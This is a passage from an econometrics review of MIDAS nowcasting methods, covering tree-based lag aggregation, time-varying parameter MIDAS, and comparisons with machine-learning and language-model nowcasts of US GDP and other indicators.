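Corillon, Smeekes and Wilms (2026), in *Sparse Tree-Based Aggregation for Time Series Regressions*, extend the step functions that MIDAS researchers borrowed from volatility forecasting, rather than using smooth polynomial curves. Their method, StarTime, determines where the steps fall.

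It arranges the lags in a tree. For a monthly predictor with a year of lags, the 12 months are the leaves, the four quarters are the branches and the year is the root. Each of these 17 points has a parameter $\gamma$, and a month's weight is the sum of the parameters on its path to the root. Suppose only three are nonzero: 0.02 for the year, 0.05 for the latest quarter and 0.10 for the latest month. The latest month then has a weight of 0.17, the two before it have 0.07 each, and the other nine have 0.02 each.

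If the matrix $A$ adds up the paths, StarTime minimises

$$\frac{1}{2T}\lVert y-X\beta\rVert^2+\lambda_1\lVert\gamma\rVert_1+\lambda_2\lVert\beta\rVert_1, \qquad \beta=A\gamma$$

The first penalty gives neighbouring lags the same weight, and the second removes lags altogether. With $\lambda_1=0$, the method is the ordinary LASSO on unrestricted lag weights. An optional last step re-estimates the coefficients on the chosen sums by OLS to undo the shrinkage.

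Corillon and colleagues compared StarTime with midasml, the R package for the sparse-group method of Babii and colleagues, using 100 quarters and three monthly predictors. When the true weights followed smooth Beta curves, StarTime estimated them slightly more accurately than midasml, even though its steps could not match them. Ordinary restricted MIDAS, with a separate smooth curve for each predictor, did better than both. (A version of StarTime tuned with knowledge of the true weights matched it, but no forecaster could use that.)

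When the weights were equal across all 12 months, StarTime did best and midasml did much worse, with a mean squared error in the weights of 0.017. That error fell to 0.006 with 200 quarters. Corillon and colleagues suggest that equal weights don't fit midasml's smoothness restrictions. This is puzzling, because the first Legendre polynomial is a constant, so midasml can represent equal weights exactly. The package's default settings or too strong a penalty seem more likely causes. The comparison also measures the accuracy of the weights, not of the forecasts. The predictors had a persistence of only 0.2, so their lags were much less collinear than those of most survey indicators.

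The same paper applied StarTime to the daily volatility of 30 US stocks, where forecasters have long used fixed steps of a day, a week and a month. With about four years of data in each estimation window, StarTime often selected exactly these steps. The fixed steps still gave the best forecasts overall, especially for the next day. With one year of data, StarTime's steps were less stable.

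## From 2020: changing coefficients and competition from machine learning

In the second quarter of 2020, US GDP fell further than in any quarter since records began in 1947, and in the third it rebounded by almost as much. A forecaster using a regression with fixed lag weights has to nowcast such quarters with weights estimated in calmer times, and once those quarters are in the sample, they can distort the estimates for years. Some researchers responded with MIDAS models whose coefficients and error variances change over time. Others compared MIDAS with machine-learning methods.

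### How one quarter can set the weights

Suppose a forecaster has 100 ordinary quarters of an indicator with variance 1, followed by a quarter in which it is 20 standard deviations below its average. In a regression on this indicator alone, the extreme quarter accounts for about 400 of the 500 units of squared variation, so it gets about 80% of the weight in the slope estimate. If the slope is normally 0.5 but was 1 in the extreme quarter, the OLS estimate is about 0.9. Nowcasts for ordinary quarters then react almost twice as strongly to the indicator as they should.

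With a year of monthly lags, a single extreme month appears in four rows of the data. April 2020 is lag 2 for the second quarter of 2020, lag 5 for the third, lag 8 for the fourth and lag 11 for the first quarter of 2021. Suppose only April was extreme, at −20, and GDP growth was 8 points below normal in the second quarter and 8 points above normal in the third. Free weights fit this with about 0.4 at lag 2 and −0.4 at lag 5. The negative weight reflects the reopening of the economy in 2020, and there is no reason to expect it in another year. An exponential Almon curve cannot change sign, and a quadratic cannot turn that quickly, but fitting these quarters still distorts both curves' weights at every lag.

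One remedy is to give extreme quarters less influence. If the forecaster assumes that the error in the extreme quarter has ten times the usual standard deviation, weighted least squares divides that quarter's squared variation by 100. The quarter's share in the slope estimate falls from 80% to 4%, and the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.52.

### When neighbouring months move apart

Weights estimated before 2020 can also give poor nowcasts, because errors in collinear lag weights offset each other only while the months keep moving together. In the 12-lag example with 100 quarters, the standard error of a free weight on the latest month is 0.23. If that month is 10 standard deviations below average and the others are normal, the typical error in the nowcast is 2.3 times the usual regression error. With a quadratic Almon lag, the typical nowcast error is 0.74 times the usual regression error.

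That advantage requires the curve to be right. If monthly GDP growth equals an indicator's growth, the correct five-month weights are 1/3, 2/3, 1, 2/3 and 1/3. When the indicator grows at a steady rate, three times the average of the latest three months gives the same answer, so a forecaster who had seen only steady growth could not have told the two sets of weights apart. But if the indicator falls by 4% in March and 12% in April, then rises by 6% in both May and June, the correct weights imply that GDP fell by 8.7% in the second quarter, while the three-month average is zero and implies no change.

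### A MIDAS model whose coefficients change

Letting coefficients change is much easier with Almon's polynomial than with exponential Almon weights. According to Chan, Poon and Zhu (2025), in *Time-Varying Parameter MIDAS Models*, an earlier model with changing exponential Almon weights took so much computation that it could handle only one high-frequency predictor. Chan and colleagues use weights that are linear in their parameters. With one predictor and one lag of GDP growth, their model is

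$$y_t = \alpha_t + \rho_t y_{t-1} + \beta_t\sum_{k=0}^{K} w_{k,t}\,x_{t-k/m} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad w_{k,t} = \theta_{0,t} + \theta_{1,t}k + \dots + \theta_{p,t}k^p$$

Every coefficient, including those of the lag polynomial, follows a random walk, so its value each quarter is last quarter's value plus a small random step. A second version replaces the powers of $k$ with sines and cosines.

As in other MIDAS models, the weights must sum to one, here in every quarter. For a quadratic over 12 lags, this means

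$$12\,\theta_{0,t} + 66\,\theta_{1,t} + 506\,\theta_{2,t} = 1$$

Individual weights can still be negative, but like any normalised curve, this one cannot represent coefficients that sum to zero. Chan and colleagues point out that a forecaster doesn't need the normalisation, which is useful mainly for interpreting the slope.

Estimation alternates between two linear problems. If the lag weights are given, the predictor's weighted average is a known number for each quarter, which leaves a regression with slowly changing coefficients. If the slopes are given, the only unknowns are the polynomial coefficients, which also enter linearly. The algorithm draws the slopes and the polynomial coefficients in turn, each from a normal distribution, and adjusts the polynomial coefficients so that the weights sum to one. In a test with constant coefficients and 500 observations, 10,000 draws took about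 ten seconds, compared with four minutes for Beta weights, which need a slower sampling method.

#### Changing volatility and outliers

The error in quarter $t$ has variance $\lambda_t e^{g_t}$. The term $g_t$ follows a random walk and captures lasting changes in volatility. At the prior mean, the standard deviation of the error changes by only about 5% in a typical quarter, which is far too slow to capture the jump in volatility in the spring of 2020. The factor $\lambda_t$ applies to a single quarter. It gives the errors a t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, and reduces the influence of extreme quarters, as weighted least squares does.

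This matters particularly when coefficients can change. Without $\lambda_t$, an extreme quarter may be mistaken for a change in the slope, and if the slope follows a random walk, its estimate stays at the new value until later data move it back.

The prior's effect also depends on how the polynomial is written, as the effect of a LASSO penalty does. Under the prior, every coefficient typically changes by about 0.01 a quarter. If the program uses raw powers without rescaling the lag numbers, a change of that size in the coefficient on $k^2$ moves the weight at lag 5 by 0.25 before the other coefficients adjust, which is large for a weight that might be 0.1. Orthogonal polynomials would make the prior easier to control.

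### Nowcasts with changing slopes

Chan and colleagues nowcast US GDP growth from monthly industrial production, a weekly index of financial conditions and the daily gap between long and short interest rates. They used the editions of the data available at the time, so their nowcasts did not benefit from later revisions. The comparison with fixed-parameter MIDAS is also fair, because both models used the same predictors and curves. The choice of financial index still benefits from hindsight, because a forecaster in 1990 could not have chosen it. Its published editions begin only in 2011, and for earlier years Chan and colleagues relied on editions compiled by other researchers.

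The table covers nowcasts made at the end of each quarter from 1990 to 2019 with Almon polynomials and normal errors. All figures are relative to a regression of GDP growth on its last two values.

| What changes over time | Root mean squared error | Error of the whole distribution | Error of the 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Volatility | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
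| Lag weights | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Slopes | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Slopes and lag weights | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Slopes and volatility | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

Letting the slopes change reduced the mean squared error by about 10% compared with the fixed version. Letting the lag weights change as well made the nowcasts slightly worse. This is expected with collinear lags, which make it hard to estimate the timing of an effect and even harder to estimate changes in it. No version let only the intercept change, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from tracking a slow decline in average growth.

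The last column measures how well a model nowcasts bad outcomes. If the model gives a 10% probability that GDP growth will be below $Q$, the error is $0.1(y-Q)$ when actual growth $y$ is above $Q$ and $0.9(Q-y)$ when it is below. With $Q$ at −1%, the error is 0.4 if growth is 3% and 1.8 if growth is −3%. Letting the slopes and volatility change reduced the average error by almost a quarter relative to the fixed model. Some of this reduction may come from setting $Q$ closer to actual growth in ordinary quarters, not from warning of recessions.

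#### More predictors

Chan and colleagues then added 12 monthly predictors and used a prior that shrinks most coefficients, and most of their changes over time, towards zero. The best version, with changing volatility and t errors, had a relative error of 0.85, compared with 0.94 for the sparse-group LASSO with Almon polynomials and 0.98 for the Bayesian group LASSO. But the same prior with constant volatility gave 1.14, worse than the simple benchmark. Changing coefficients can evidently increase the error when the model has to use them to explain volatile quarters. The comparison did not include a fixed-coefficient model with this prior and changing volatility, so the prior or the volatility may account for much of the improvement over the LASSO.

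The evidence for changing coefficients became weaker when the evaluation included the pandemic. Like Dark and Harris, Chan and colleagues used a procedure that discards clearly inferior models. For nowcasts of the whole distribution at the end of the quarter, it kept eight models before the pandemic, all with changing coefficients. When the sample ran to mid-2021, it kept 16, of which 11 (69%) had changing coefficients. Such models made up 75% of the 48 candidates, so they were no longer more likely than the others to be kept.

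#### How well Almon's polynomial replaces the usual curves

Simulations in the same paper compared Almon polynomials with the true Beta weights, using three predictors, a frequency ratio of 12 and constant coefficients. The polynomials' mean squared forecast error was 8% higher with 50 observations, 6% with 100 and 1% with 500. These losses are small, although the true Beta curves were themselves low-degree polynomials, as in the similar test by Babii and colleagues.

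A second experiment used exponential Almon weights and gave similar results, but it barely tested the curve's shape. It used parameters that Ghysels and colleagues had chosen to illustrate different shapes over 252 daily lags. In the simulation as written, the 12 weights on each predictor differ by less than 3%.

### A benchmark of 12 methods

Machine-learning methods can represent nonlinear relationships, such as when a fall in orders matters more in a recession. *Benchmarking Econometric and Machine Learning Methodologies in Nowcasting* (Hopp, 2022) compared 12 methods for nowcasting US GDP growth. They included an LSTM, a neural network that reads a series in order and learns which past information to retain, and a Bayesian vector autoregression (VAR), which shrinks the model's many coefficients. The MIDAS version fitted a separate regression with exponential Almon weights for each predictor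 and averaged the nowcasts.

The table gives root mean squared errors relative to a forecast from GDP's own past, averaged over five nowcast dates per quarter.

| Method | 1972–1983 | 2005–2010 | 2016 to late 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| LSTM | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| MIDAS | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Dynamic factor model | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| OLS | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
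| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

MIDAS came third in Hopp's overall ranking, which also rewarded stable nowcasts. In the last period, its nowcast moved by an average of 0.18 percentage points from one date to the next, compared with 0.30 for the LSTM and 0.52 for the Bayesian VAR.

Hopp notes that MIDAS had trouble with extreme values, while OLS did quite well in the second and third quarters of 2020. Averaging nowcasts from single-indicator regressions can explain this even if the lag weights are sound. Suppose each indicator equals GDP growth plus independent noise with the same variance as GDP growth. A regression on any one indicator then has a slope of 0.5. If GDP falls by 8%, the average of many such nowcasts is a fall of only 4%, because averaging removes the noise but leaves the slope at 0.5. If the forecaster instead averages 20 indicators first and runs one regression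 on the average, the slope is 0.95 and the nowcast is a fall of 7.6%. Averaging separate nowcasts is therefore a poor choice for extreme quarters, even though it did well in calmer ones.

#### Revised data and missing months

The benchmark deleted recent values to imitate publication delays, but it used revised data, which are more accurate than the figures a forecaster would have had in 2008. None of the models was pretrained, so none could have memorised the outcomes. Most models, including MIDAS and the LSTM, kept the coefficients estimated on data to the end of 2015 throughout the last test period, while the Bayesian VAR could update its coefficients with newer data. Hopp considers this advantage minimal because the training samples cover decades. That is plausible in ordinary quarters, but a single quarter like the second of 2020 can change the estimates substantially.

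Hopp also filled missing months with the average of the series for every method except the dynamic factor model, so MIDAS did not handle the ragged edge in its usual way. Suppose a MIDAS regression puts weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the third, second and first months of the quarter. When only the first month is known, it gets a fifth of the total weight, and the rest goes to historical averages. Re-estimating the regression for that date could put all the weight on the months that are known. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that this version of MIDAS was less accurate than the LSTM, but weak evidence about MIDAS in general.

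### Gaussian processes with MIDAS lag weights

Nonlinear methods can also use MIDAS weights to shorten their list of inputs. Hauzenberger, Marcellino and colleagues (2024), in *Nowcasting with Mixed Frequency Data Using Gaussian Processes*, first compress the monthly lags with a weight curve and then estimate an unknown function $f$ of the results. A Gaussian process is a prior over such functions. It assumes that quarters with similar predictor values have similar outcomes:

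$$\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(f(x_t),f(x_s)\bigr) = \xi\exp\Bigl(-\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert x_t-x_s\rVert^2\Bigr)$$

Here $x_t$ contains the compressed predictors and past values of the target, $\xi$ is the variance of the function, and $\lambda$ controls how quickly similarity fades.

Suppose $\xi$ and the error variance are both 1, and the only past quarter had growth 4 points below average. If the new quarter has the same predictor values, the prediction is 2 points below average. If the squared distance between the two quarters' predictor values, multiplied by $\lambda$, is 9, the prediction is only 0.02 points below average. An extreme quarter therefore has little influence on nowcasts for ordinary quarters. But the nowcast also returns to the average when the predictors are unlike anything in the sample, which is when a forecaster needs it to move away from the average.

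The form of the lag polynomial also affects the distances between quarters. With unscaled powers, the regressor with the largest multipliers would dominate these distances, and that regressor emphasises the oldest months.

Hauzenberger and colleagues used up to about 120 monthly predictors to forecast US GDP growth and inflation from the early 1990s. They combined linear and nonlinear models with several weighting schemes, including equal weights, free weights, Almon polynomials, orthogonal polynomials and exponential Almon weights. This makes the comparison unusually fair to MIDAS, because the linear models had the same inputs and a modern shrinkage prior. (The formula they print for the exponential Almon lag adds two exponentials instead of multiplying them, which is probably a slip.)

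Nonlinear functions were competitive in nowcasts but helped more with forecasts of later quarters. Free lag weights were rarely among the best, and a lag polynomial usually improved accuracy. Letting volatility change over time helped whichever function or weights the model used. Hauzenberger and colleagues describe the evaluation as pseudo real-time, which normally means using revised data cut off at each forecast date. Their models learned only from the data available up to that date, so pretraining was not a concern.

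### A neural network in place of the weight curve

A more radical approach lets a neural network learn how to combine the lags. *Mixed-Frequency Time Series Forecasting via Depth-Separable Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) uses three networks in sequence. The first turns each month's 20 daily values of a series into a few monthly numbers, the second turns the three months of each quarter into quarterly numbers, and the third makes the forecast. All daily series share the first network and all monthly series share the second, which reduces the number of parameters. The published settings still imply about 60,000 parameters, and the first training sample had 148 quarters.

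The forecasts covered US GDP, consumption, investment, government spending and the price deflator. The predictor data ended with the previous quarter, so these were one-quarter-ahead forecasts, not nowcasts. The table gives root mean squared errors over all five series, in standard deviations.

| Method | Predictors | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | quarterly | 0.56 | 2.87 |
| LSTM | quarterly | 0.56 | 2.01 |
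| Exponential Almon MIDAS with VAR | quarterly, monthly | 0.70 | 4.31 |
| Beta MIDAS with VAR | quarterly, monthly | 0.77 | 3.31 |
| Beta MIDAS with LSTM | quarterly, monthly, daily | 0.56 | 1.99 |
| Bayesian mixed-frequency VAR | quarterly, monthly | 0.54 | 1.63 |
| Three-stage network | quarterly, monthly, daily | 0.52 | 1.59 |

Wang and colleagues call the first MIDAS baseline an Almon polynomial, but its formula is the exponential Almon. They attribute the poor results of the linear MIDAS models to rigid lag weights. A simpler explanation is the number of predictors. After MIDAS has combined the months, each equation still contains 56 monthly predictors, four quarterly ones and five lagged targets. If the coefficients are estimated by OLS from 168 quarters, estimating these 65 adds 64% to the error variance, whereas estimating the nine in the quarterly VAR adds 6%. That difference alone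 would raise the root mean squared error by about a quarter, roughly the difference between 0.56 and 0.70. A fair test would have used a penalised MIDAS regression or averaged separate forecasts.

The network's lead over the Bayesian VAR was 3% before the pandemic and 2% afterwards, with 20 quarters in each period. Both leads are too small to rank the two models.

The data also include information that was not available at the time being forecast. One of the daily predictors marks recessions as dated by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which announces its dates long after the event. The NBER announced only in July 2021 that the pandemic recession had ended in April 2020. A forecast for the third quarter of 2020 could therefore use an indicator showing that the recession was over, about a year before the NBER announced it. The network had this series, but the Bayesian VAR,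 which used no daily data, did not. Wang and colleagues also do not say that they used data as first published.

Their simulations favoured the network more directly. They built the target from randomly chosen functions, including $\cos(\pi x)$, $(1-|x|)^2$ and $2\sqrt{|x|}-1$. These three have the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so they are uncorrelated with $x$ when its distribution is symmetric around zero. No linear regression on the daily or monthly values can detect such an effect, whatever its lag weights.

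### Language models that search the web

Pretrained models create a new problem for evaluation because their training data may include the outcomes they are asked to forecast. A language model trained on text from 2024, for example, may reproduce the GDP growth figure for 2023 from that text instead of forecasting it. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that telling a model to ignore events after a certain date only partly suppresses its knowledge of them. The same concern applies to foundation models for time series, such as Lag-Llama, if their training data include the series being forecast or others that moved with it.

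Zhao and colleagues avoided this by collecting every nowcast before the official release. Four language models with web search (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3) made hourly nowcasts of 16 US indicators released between December 2025 and May 2026. Later revisions could not enter the nowcasts either, so this is the cleanest design of the recent comparisons. But it includes no MIDAS model. It compares the language models with a time-series model based on each indicator's own past, nowcasts from five regional Federal Reserve banks, and the median forecast of economists surveyed by Bloomberg.

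#### Measuring surprises by share prices

The main score weights the indicators by how much they move share prices. For each release, Zhao and colleagues calculated how far a model's nowcast was from the Bloomberg median and multiplied this by the usual reaction of share prices to a surprise of that size. They compared the result with the actual price change around the release. If SS is the sum of squared errors in predicting these price changes, the score is

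$$\frac{\text{SS}_{\text{median}}-\text{SS}_{\text{model}}}{\text{SS}_{\text{median}}+\text{SS}_{\text{model}}}$$

The best language model, GPT-5, scored 0.004, meaning its squared error was 0.8% lower than the Bloomberg median's, which is statistically a tie. The other language models did somewhat worse than the median, and all but the smaller Qwen3 model beat the simple time-series model. Language models did relatively well on production and housing and badly on consumer prices and retail sales. For GDP, the Bloomberg median already had a small error, and none of the models materially improved on it.

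A second measure was the earnings from a simulated one-dollar bet placed every hour, at prediction-market prices, on the range containing the latest nowcast. For GDP, three of the four language models earned more than the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, and only the New York Fed's did better. GPT-5's nowcasts produced 1,423 such bets on growth in the first quarter of 2026, but all depended on the same GDP release, so they are much closer to one independent observation than to 1,423.

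#### Did the models copy other nowcasts?

The models were instructed to look for trackers and expert consensus, so they could have repeated published nowcasts. Zhao and colleagues looked for signs of copying and found none. The models' last nowcasts typically differed from the Atlanta Fed's by 0.75 times the usual size of a surprise, and GPT-5's largest revisions did not cluster around the Atlanta Fed's updates. This rules out simple copying, but a model may still use a published nowcast as one of many inputs, in which case good results would depend partly on the econometric models behind that nowcast.

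How the models are used also affects their scores. In July and August 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.080 alone and 0.020 as a team in which one copy did the research and another checked it. The team stayed closer to the Bloomberg median and got the direction of the surprise right in 54% of cases, compared with 38% for the model alone. All the models date from 2025, so the results probably understate what newer ones can do.

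MIDAS could easily be added to this comparison even now. A language model has to make its nowcasts before the release, but a MIDAS regression uses only the data in its estimation sample, so a researcher could estimate it afterwards on archived editions of the data for each date and score it on the same releases.
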